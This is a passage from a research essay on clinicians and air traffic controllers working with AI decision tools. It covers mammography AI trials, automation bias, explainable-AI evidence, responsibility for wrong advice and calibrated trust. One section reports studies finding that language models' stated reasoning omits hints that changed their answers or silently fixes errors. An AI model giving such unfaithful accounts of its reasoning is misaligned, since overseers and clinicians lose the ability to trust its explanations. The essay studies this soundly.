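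### CAD in everyday use

Procter and colleagues' statement that the tool "was never adopted" may be true of the UK screening programme, but CAD became routine in the United States after Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying extra for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, radiologists recalled 12.8% of healthy women after the introduction, up from 9.8% before. Biopsies increased by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found did not change significantly.

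Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study in 2015, covering about 626,000 digital mammograms from 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Radiologists and facilities had not adopted CAD at random, so this comparison cannot prove that it made anyone worse. But if CAD had a large benefit, a study of this size should have found some sign of it.

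A British trial was more favourable to CAD. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008 that, in live screening, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. So CAD could be good enough to replace a second reader, even though it added little for American radiologists who already read alone.

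### Deep-learning systems in live screening

Newer systems use deep learning, in which a model learns from very large numbers of mammograms instead of relying mainly on features that engineers defined. The most important trial is MASAI, which Kristina Lång and colleagues ran in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening.

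The AI in MASAI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher. The protocol advised radiologists to recall women in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. With AI, they recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 1.9% without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The 44% refers to readings rather than hours, and a radiologist may spend longer on a case if nobody else will look at it.

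A higher detection rate is not necessarily a benefit, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Readers missed some of these on the earlier mammogram, while others grew later. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

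Two other large studies, in Germany and South Korea, point the same way:

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Women recalled, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random assignment; mostly one reader with AI against two without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers, who chose whether to use AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
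| AI-STREAM, South Korea | The same radiologist before and after seeing the AI's output | 5.7 and 5.0 | 4.5% in both |

PRAIM was the largest study, with about 463,000 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists chose when to use AI, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's, even though Nora Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases read with and without it. AI-STREAM, by Yun-Woo Chang and colleagues, is closer to the older experiments, but radiologists who know they will look again may take less care the first time.

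PRAIM also tested giving advice after the radiologist's own decision. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI considered it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. This happened in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. This timing meant that radiologists did not have to examine prompts on features they had already noticed. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues had similarly proposed not repeating prompts on features that readers had already marked.

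In Stockholm, the ScreenTrustCAD study treated AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed mammograms from about 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported that flags from one radiologist and the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for flags from the two radiologists. A later paper, *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), examined the outcomes of the discussions. Radiologists recalled about 14% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but about 5% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, about 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

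The radiologists may have been good at picking out the AI's serious findings. Or they may have required too much evidence before recalling a woman, and dismissed cancers that they would have investigated if a colleague had raised them. Counting the cancers that later appeared among the women they did not recall would help to decide between these explanations.

### Readers who follow wrong advice

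Better average results have not removed the problem that Alberdi and colleagues found. Researchers call it automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it. Inside Precision Medicine reported that the experiment was the first to examine directly how AI affects mammogram readers at every level of experience. Each radiologist classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

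| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the same people would have done alone. Choosing a neighbouring category on the scale also counted as an error, even if it would not have changed the woman's care. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is hard to explain unless the suggestions strongly influenced them.

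Experience seems to have protected readers here, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the most harm among the most skilled readers. But Dratsch's team grouped readers by experience and gave them an explicit classification, while Povyakalo's team grouped them by test scores and studied prompts that often failed to mark the hardest cancers. Neither result is a safe basis for exempting any group of staff from testing.

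Strong warnings that a tool can make mistakes may help, but a line in the manual is probably not enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments in which participants searched for cancers with a CAD system that was sometimes wrong. Telling them beforehand about its benefits or drawbacks made no difference in the first experiment. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second. The third experiment, where cancers were rarer, had a similar result.

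Large trials can show a benefit even though readers follow wrong advice. In the formula above, a large h does limited harm if the tool rarely misses a cancer and g is also large. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the main test cases, a rate the researchers chose in order to study errors. MASAI measured the net result with the tool's own error rate, and any cancers that readers missed because of the AI count against the AI in the totals. But the totals don't show which women had those cancers. A tool can find more cancers overall while shifting the risk of a missed cancer from one group to another, for example from women whose cancers show up as specks of calcium to women whose cancers do not.

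### Was the lack of reasons to blame?

Procter and colleagues argue that the older tool failed to show an improvement "partly as a consequence of its inability to provide accounts of its behaviour". The 2005 joint paper, which they cite for the failure, reports that readers wanted to explain the prompts but struggled to, and that they sometimes dismissed correct ones. On 113 occasions in the trial, a reader who had recalled a cancer without the prompt missed it when it was correctly marked. A good reason beside the mark might have prevented some of these misses, but this is a guess, because nobody gave readers a version of ImageChecker that offered reasons.

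The false prompts are at least as good an explanation. In one study, ImageChecker placed an average of 2.06 prompts per case, or about 2,060 for every 1,000 women. If six of those women had cancer and the tool marked every cancer in both views, only 12 of the 2,060 prompts, or about one in 170, would be on a cancer. Readers therefore had good reason to expect the next prompt to be false. In PRAIM, about one alert in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis. The figures are not exactly comparable, because PRAIM's alerts appeared only when a radiologist had already judged the case normal, but radiologists had far more reason to look again when one appeared.

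The newer systems in these trials gave radiologists scores, labels and marked areas, but not the kind of reason that one radiologist gives another, such as "these specks follow an artery". Radiologists still found more cancers with them. This is strong evidence that a tool can help without explaining its output, and the wide adoption of CAD in America is evidence that clinicians will use such a tool. It does not prove that reasons are useless, because the new trials changed the accuracy of the tool, the number of marks, the timing of advice and the number of readers all at once, and a score out of ten is more informative than a bare mark.

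Procter and colleagues anticipated the objection that a better tool would not need to account for itself, and made three replies. The first is that an AI system's performance can vary between types of lesion, sets of data and places, and can drift over time. They argued that such changes are hard to detect without accounts of the system's behaviour. In Scottish screening data, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues found in 2023 that a software upgrade on the mammography machines changed how often an AI system flagged cases, so its threshold needed resetting. MASAI cannot rule out such problems elsewhere, because it used one AI system and one make of machine in one region, with mostly experienced radiologists. But the Scottish researchers found the change by counting flags, without explanations from the system. Good monitoring therefore meets much of this concern, except for rare types of cancer,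 where a problem could take years to show up in the figures.

Their second reply is that radiologists demonstrate their trustworthiness continually, rather than once and for all, by leaving comments, explaining doubtful features and answering questions as they work. The trials hardly test this. Every examination in MASAI still had at least one human reader, so a radiologist was always there to do these things. Replacing all the readers with a very accurate system would be a better test.

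The third reply is that even a system as good as a radiologist would have to explain its results, because clinicians need those explanations to account for their own decisions. Screening in Sweden and Germany evidently carried on with only scores and marks, so radiologists could justify routine decisions with those. But the trial protocol gave them help that ordinary work may not. A Swedish radiologist who recalled a woman with a score in the top 1% could point to the protocol's advice. It is less clear, and none of the results show, what a radiologist could say after overruling the AI in a case that turned out to be cancer, or after accepting a low score that turned out to be wrong.

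The evidence therefore supports the ethnographers' description of the work better than their explanation of why the tool failed. Readers did interpret prompts for themselves. They also treated missing prompts as evidence, which the experiments suggest was sometimes harmful. The old tool might still have been useful if it had given reasons for its prompts. Testing this would require giving readers the same tool, with the same errors, with and without reasons.

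### What to measure, and what to watch

A joint test has to reproduce the way the hospital will use the tool. If the hospital plans to replace a second reader with the tool, the test should compare that arrangement with two readers and the hospital's own method of settling disagreements. The results should include cancers found, women recalled, interval cancers and staff time. In Britain, the EDITH trial, which the government announced in 2025, is due to compare AI-assisted reading with existing practice for nearly 700,000 women.

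Following Povyakalo and colleagues, an assurer would ask for these totals to be broken down by how difficult the cancer was to detect, how skilled the reader was, and whether the tool was right. The last breakdown needs a planned set of test cases, because the tool's misses may be too rare to study in live screening. Alberdi and colleagues suggested occasionally adding made-up cases with wrong prompts to readers' normal workload, to remind them what the tool gets wrong. An assurer could also use these cases to measure over-reliance, but staff would have to agree, and someone would have to make sure that no woman was sent a letter based on a made-up case.

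Testing should also continue after installation. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, and patients may have differed between the two periods. Mammogram readers could lose skill in a similar way. In *When AI meets radiologists*, Møhl describes skilled vision as acquired through apprenticeship and practice, and radiologists who read 44% fewer mammograms get less practice. Periodic tests without the tool would reveal any decline.

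Fieldwork before a test can show what the test should vary. Readers in the older trial worked alone, a third of their cases were cancers, and they had none of the earlier mammograms or medical records they would have used in a clinic. Hartswood and colleagues argued that clinical trials miss the collaborative side of medical work, and Alberdi and colleagues agreed that these differences could change how readers use prompts. An observer can find out which differences matter at a particular centre. For instance, if second readers there rely on the first reader's comments, a trial without written comments would test a different job from the one they do.

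Observation can also help to explain a result afterwards. The German radiologists did not accept 2,882 of the AI's alerts. A log can record how long each alert stayed on the screen, and follow-up can show which women had cancer. But a radiologist who closes an alert in four seconds may have recognised a harmless scar they had examined a minute earlier, or may have stopped taking alerts seriously by the end of a long session. Someone sitting beside them could often tell which, and the hospital would need to know before deciding whether to change the threshold or the length of the session.

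## Giving operators explanations they can answer for

Explanations usually make clinicians trust an AI tool more, but recent experiments offer much weaker evidence that they help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Clinicians also need explanations to justify their decisions to other people. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of an AI score may have to defend the decision to a colleague that afternoon, to the woman a week later and to an inquiry years afterwards. Procter and colleagues argue that research on explainable AI has mostly considered a single user at a screen and neglected what that user then has to say to others.

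Clinicians' reputations are at stake whatever the tool contributed, so advice given without reasons can leave them answerable for a decision they cannot fully explain.

### Accounts of a single decision

Suppose a hospital team decides to remove a woman's breast tumour and leave the rest of the breast. The formal account is the entry on the record form, which gives the tumour's size and type and the chosen operation. A surgeon who missed the discussion can read the entry months later, but will find only what the team wrote down.

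During the discussion, a nurse asks why the team isn't removing the whole breast. The radiologist gives a situated account by pointing to the image and explaining that there is a single small tumour. People also give situated accounts without being asked, because they suspect a misunderstanding or to comment on what they are doing.

Much of the decision needs no explanation. When the radiologist measures the tumour on the screen, everyone present can see what the measurement is for. Procter and colleagues regard this natural accountability as the ideal for AI, though they doubt that any system could fully share the background knowledge this requires.

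Formal accounts are the easiest kind for software to produce. To give a situated account, software would have to recognise that someone needs one, understand the circumstances and choose words that suit the listener.

### How a cancer team reaches a decision

Procter and colleagues observed breast cancer team meetings to help design a new version of the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score that predicts how patients will fare. The team met at the start of the day, before the patients arrived, and worked through a printed list. For each patient, the responsible clinician gave a short history. A radiologist then went through the scans on a screen everyone could see, and a pathologist summarised the findings from tissue samples and handed the clinician the printed report. The clinician proposed a treatment or discussed the options with the others, then wrote the decision on the meeting's record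 form. Administrators and nurses noted the decision on their own forms.

Other people could speak out of turn if they had something relevant to add. Nurses filled in details of the patient's life, and administrators corrected errors in the record. Radiologists and pathologists said more about technical points when the clinician sounded unsure. A surprising result could start a debate.

This routine lets the hospital defend the decision. The people who produced the evidence present it to colleagues who can question it, and the clinician fills in the form as they speak. If someone later asks why the team chose that operation, the answer does not depend on one person's memory. Everyone in the room also becomes potentially accountable for the decision.

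The original index suits such a meeting well because anyone can check it. It is

0.2 × tumour size in centimetres + grade (1 to 3) + lymph node score (1 to 3)

and a higher total means a worse outlook. A two-centimetre tumour of grade 3 with a node score of 2 gives 0.4 + 3 + 2 = 5.4. If the pathologist has second thoughts and lowers the grade to 2, everyone can see that the total falls to 4.4. A score from a deep-learning system offers no such opening. A pathologist can defend a grade, but perhaps nobody in the room could defend the AI's number, and the team would have to decide who presents it and who answers questions about it.

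The researchers described how meetings usually went, but did not count how often anyone challenged a decision or find out whether the challenges led to better treatment. Their study therefore explains how a decision becomes defensible but does not show whether it is right.

### Following a rule and getting the job done

The sociologist Egon Bittner worked with Garfinkel on a study of psychiatric clinic files that looked incomplete to outsiders. Garfinkel concluded that the files were poor statistical records but adequate for showing colleagues that the clinic had dealt properly with a patient. In "The Concept of Organization" (1965), Bittner extended this interest to organisations in general. Sociologists had tended to treat formal rules as a description of how an organisation worked, and to study departures from them. Bittner wanted to know how members themselves used the rules.

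One of his answers was the "gambit of compliance". Members explain what they did in terms of rules and aims that any colleague would recognise, and so present it as compliance. The term does not imply bad faith. For example, a guideline might recommend surgery for a certain tumour. A clinician proposes tablets for a frail 88-year-old who has it, and says that the guideline assumes a patient fit for an anaesthetic. The clinician is using the guideline's purpose to justify an exception that its wording does not mention. Whether colleagues accept this or object, they are judging what the guideline requires.

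Bittner also noticed that members see an organisation as having an overall style or purpose, and use this to make sense of tasks that would look odd in isolation. Members of the cancer team, for example, can explain why three people write the same decision on three forms, which might seem wasteful to a visitor. One form is for the doctor's record, one for the clinic's administration and one for the patient's nursing care.

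Bittner's idea of a "gambit of compliance" weakens the case for explaining every AI output. Radiologists in the Swedish trial could justify a recall by citing a protocol that advised it, whether or not anyone knew why the score was high. The idea also suggests that an explanation may satisfy colleagues without helping the patient, since a heat map can give a clinician something to write on the form even when the advice is wrong. An assurer therefore has to test separately how explanations affect decisions.

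### Ways of explaining an output

Procter and colleagues associate explanations of a whole system with formal accounts, and explanations of a single output with situated ones. The usual whole-system explanation is a set of performance figures, which a developer gets by running the tool on cases with known diagnoses and counting the right and wrong answers. Suppose a tool flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. Among 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, it will flag about five with cancer and 50 without. A radiologist can then tell a colleague that roughly one flagged woman in 11 has cancer, which is a sensible reason to look again. But the figures do not show whether a particular flagged woman is more likely than the others to have cancer. Procter and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for different features and regions of the breast, because readers of the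 older mammography prototype already judged its prompts by where they appeared.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. One way to make them is to cover a small patch, record how far the score falls, and repeat this across the image. Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging studies, instead uses the model's internal calculations to work out how strongly the score depends on each pattern the model has detected. It then colours the places where the influential patterns occur. A clinician can point to the coloured area in a meeting, but the map does not show what was suspicious about it. A bright patch over a lump could reflect the lump's spiky edge, its density or a metal clip from an earlier biopsy.

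A counterfactual is a slightly altered version of the case that would have received a different output. The software looks for the image x′ closest to the original x for which the model's output f(x′) differs from f(x). It might generate a mammogram in which the lump has a smooth edge and the classification changes from "suspicious" to "normal". The radiologist can then examine the real edge and judge whether it is as irregular as the model's output implies. Pointing to the edge comes close to the kind of reason one radiologist gives another. But many small changes might alter the output, and the mathematically closest image may be one that no real breast could produce.

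Software can also retrieve similar past cases. A model converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the cases with the closest lists and shows their confirmed diagnoses. Cai and colleagues built such a tool for prostate biopsies in 2019, after noticing that pathologists searched online for comparable images. Clinicians already know how to assess an argument like "four of the five closest cases were cancer". However, images with similar numbers may differ in a medically important way. If the same model classifies the new case and chooses the comparisons, one mistake can affect both.

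Procter and colleagues propose giving users several kinds of explanation to consult one after another. That might work in a cancer meeting, but a radiologist with 150 mammograms to read has little time for it, and a controller talking to a pilot by radio has even less. For a conflict warning, a display of where the two aircraft will cross and how far apart they will be is probably more useful than any of these techniques.

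### Better decisions or more agreement

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions reported an improvement.

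The second result is less encouraging than it looks. The 23 include an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The extra gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant, and when the heat maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two of them reported a benefit and two reported harm.

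Both studies that reported a benefit had clinicians compare alternatives. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of heat maps, and in the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The designs are promising, but the samples were tiny. The strongest evidence for counterfactuals comes from a randomised experiment with 118 people, who understood and trusted them more than heat maps. The participants were not experts, though, and greater trust is not a benefit if the advice is wrong.

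Even a real gain in people's accuracy can be misleading, because they may also be overriding less of the AI's wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With the first of four interfaces, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richer fourth interface, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

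If there are only two possible answers, the gains and losses combine as they did for the mammography prompts, giving a net gain of 5.1 percentage points (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). People agreed with the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right, but they had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. On a type of case where the AI was right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and a hospital that saw only the overall gain would not know this.

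Some experiments are more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes cases where a person and the AI had both been wrong, but the AI's explanation led the person to the right answer.

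The largest recent test with radiologists used written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with advice from GPT-4, now an old language model. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

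| Advice | Cases where GPT-4's first choice was right | How often radiologists followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Their table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of possible diagnoses, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning also accepted 94% of correct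 diagnoses when the reasoning contained errors, compared with 91% when it was sound. If they were checking the steps, the errors should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis.

The step-by-step version also gave one more correct answer than the single diagnosis. It still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, although this restriction excluded many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

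Explanations can do less to improve diagnoses when doctors are already accurate. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 doctors diagnose lung conditions with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format affected the doctors' speed, mental effort and trust, but not their accuracy, which averaged over 95% even with the less reliable version of the AI. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but a buyer could not have learned which format was safest by asking them which they preferred.

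### Explanations from language models

Procter and colleagues published their analysis in 2023, before most hospitals had seriously considered conversational tools. A language model can now give a pathologist a technical explanation and a patient a simple one, and rephrase either when the listener does not follow. This meets much of the demand for situated accounts. However, the model still depends on people to describe the situation, and may miss cues such as a nurse looking unconvinced.

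Conversation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on the system too much, and a version of the assistant that used language models increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people given an explanation believe they understand more than they do.

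A more basic objection is that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has omitted something that changed the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several studies in which models frequently did this. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes similar results when researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, and cases where a model made a mistake in its written steps and corrected it in the final answer without saying so.

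Another method is to remove one step of the reasoning at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applies it to 100 questions in the style of American medical exams, and counts a step as causal only if removing it changes the model's answer. In a separate test with 150 such questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that the explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise notes that an answer can be correct and complete even if the stated reasoning did not produce it.

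However, the removal test can miss a genuine reason when other reasons support the same answer. A doctor with three good reasons for a diagnosis will not abandon it after losing one, even if all three were genuine. Easy questions often contain several clues to the right answer, which could partly explain why correct answers look less faithful. More encouragingly, some researchers have found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, although that study used only one kind of hint.

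Ethnomethodologists have reason to be less alarmed by this than engineers, because they do not treat a person's account as a report of what happened in that person's brain. When a radiologist writes that a feature looks related to hormone treatment, a colleague judges the comment by looking at the mammogram and the woman's history. People can judge an AI explanation that refers to a visible feature in the same way, whatever calculations led to it.

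That is a good defence of using such explanations to justify a single decision, but an assurer also wants to predict when the tool will fail. If the model's output really depended on the make of scanner, an accurate remark about a spiky edge would hide the problem until the hospital bought a different scanner. The assurer could require explanations to cite evidence that the operator can check, and test directly whether the tool depends on other factors. The explanation should not count as evidence of how the model works unless someone has tested it for that purpose.

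### Who answers for wrong advice

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator of an automated system a potential "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper that an operator who had little control over an accident can similarly absorb the blame for it, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots misread the confusing situation that followed. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice at flying by hand.

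Clinicians recognise the risk. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews and focus groups with 40 clinicians, managers and developers connected with one NHS trust in the English Midlands. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 wanted developers or the institution to share it, so at least 11 held both views. A junior doctor worried that if the AI wrongly recommended an invasive test, "patients might blame me, not the system." Another doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it.

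*Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 staff in Norway who test nerve and brain function. Asked about the introduction of AI, 70% were concerned about responsibility when something goes wrong, but only 25% expected more diagnostic errors. Many evidently thought AI could put staff in a difficult position even if it left patients no worse off.

Better explanations might not protect operators. An administrator told Nouis and colleagues that the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it. This is a sensible way to find faults, but Procter and colleagues warned in 2020 that an organisation can also use a tool's recorded accounts to hold staff responsible for past actions. A radiologist who overrules a score that came without an explanation can later say that the tool gave no reason for it. If the record shows a heat map over what proved to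 be a cancer, the same decision looks much worse, even if the tool had put similar maps over hundreds of harmless scars. Investigators would need to see those other maps before judging the radiologist.

Overruling a tool also becomes harder to defend as the tool improves. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Clinicians who know this may decide that agreeing with the AI is safest for them. The legal duty of human oversight achieves little if the overseer expects to be punished for disagreeing.

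Developers and hospitals can take on more of the responsibility. *Responsibility and Regulation* (Mcgarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) cites a legal argument that software developers should share the duty of care with clinicians. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) criticises research that treats trust as a user's choice, because it implies that users are to blame for trusting a bad system and draws attention away from the institutions that built and installed it.

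Some people think a well-tested tool does not need to explain each output. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, such as aspirin for most of its history, because there was good evidence that they helped. Written comments from staff in the Norwegian survey gave this view some support, linking trust to documented performance as well as to understanding. The regulator and the device makers whom Mcgarry and colleagues interviewed also emphasised careful development and trials in real clinics.

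The argument is strong for routine decisions. A doctor who prescribes aspirin can cite the trials and say that the patient resembles the people in them, and a radiologist could cite the tests of an AI tool in the same way. English law is fairly favourable to this kind of defence. A doctor is not normally negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as the practice stands up to logical analysis. Hospitals can help by writing down when staff should follow the tool, so that nobody has to invent a justification afterwards.

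The comparison with aspirin works less well for unusual patients. Doctors know many of the conditions that make aspirin dangerous and can check for them without understanding exactly how the drug works. Users of an AI tool often don't know which conditions make it unreliable. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that recommends a graded approach, in which accurate but opaque tools are acceptable for low-risk screening but high-risk treatment requires a full justification. Breast screening is hard to place in either category. If the radiologist recalls a woman, she will have more tests, which usually show that the alarm was false. But if the radiologist accepts a low score and sends her home, she may not be checked again until her next screening or until she finds a lump.

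A hospital could therefore justify most decisions with performance figures and a clear protocol, and concentrate explanations on cases where the reader and the tool disagree or the patient differs from those in the trials. To recognise such patients, staff have to know where the tool is weak.

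## Teaching and recording where the tool can be relied on

Controllers learn much of what they know about where a tool is unreliable from experience on the job and from colleagues. This knowledge lets them work safely with a tool that is sometimes wrong. But the knowledge can also be mistaken, and a software update can immediately make it outdated, so an organisation that depends on it needs ways to teach and check it.

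### What controllers say about their tools

For their 2025 study, Procter and Rouncefield watched trainees in simulator sessions and talked to instructors at a training college. They also visited the two operations rooms and interviewed 12 controllers. One controller said that a tool displayed many potential conflicts whenever the controller wanted an aircraft to climb. "At least half" of these were never conflicts, and the controller had to "get good at weeding out" the spurious ones. Another estimated that "90%" of what a tool did was "spot on", but did not fully trust it in the remaining situations, remembering having "been caught out here before".

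Both figures are impressions, and the article doesn't name the tools, so the two controllers may have been describing different software. They could also both be right about the same tool if it is much less reliable for climbs than for level flight.

Controllers on the same shift pattern form a "watch" with assistants, engineers and supervisors. They work in the same room, so they notice when a colleague uses a level or shortcut they would not have chosen, and they ask about it. One controller thought colleagues were "pretty good at sharing" such tips, including what each tool was really useful for.

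A follow-up paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes how controllers decide whether to believe a tool. They recall odd cases that they or their colleagues found worth checking, use what they know about how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision. But they could not handle today's traffic without the tools, and would gain little from them if they checked every output equally thoroughly, so they have to know which outputs need the most checking.

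### Trust contours and calibrated trust

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between situations where operators find a tool more reliable and those where they find it less reliable. In their view, a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as operators recognise these boundaries and know how to react when they cross one. They offer the idea as a correction to research that presents trust in technology as binary and static.

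Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, had already gone beyond that view. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. If trust is too high, people misuse the automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not notice that a faulty navigation system was taking them off course, and ran aground. If trust is too low, people don't use automation that would have helped, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

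A person can be well calibrated on average and still rely on a tool at the wrong moments. Lee and See therefore add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the automation's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the automation, or to changes in its capability from one moment to the next. If a tool were right 90% of the time, a controller who was 90% confident in every prediction would be calibrated overall but would have poor resolution and specificity. A controller who knew the tool's trust contours would have good resolution and specificity.

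So the newer term adds little to the definition of well-placed trust, but the field study shows how working groups acquire such trust. Lee and See thought that reputation, gossip and a group's culture probably affect trust in automation as they affect trust in people, but found very little research on this. The watches are an example of such group influence. The older approach is easier to test, because a researcher can compare how often controllers accept a tool's predictions in each situation with how often the predictions are right.

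Lee and See distinguish between trust based on a tool's past performance and trust based on an understanding of its process. Radiologists who used the old mammography software could judge it only by its performance, since they did not know how it chose what to mark. Procter and colleagues concluded that the "biography" the radiologists built up was therefore probably "partial and inaccurate". Controllers know more about their tool's process. For instance, they know that their conflict detection uses the clearances they have issued, so a controller who has not yet entered an instruction can expect the next prediction to be wrong without having seen that error before.

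General wariness seems to be a poor substitute for knowing a particular tool, so choosing sceptical staff is unlikely to solve the problem. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%.

### When an update moves the contours

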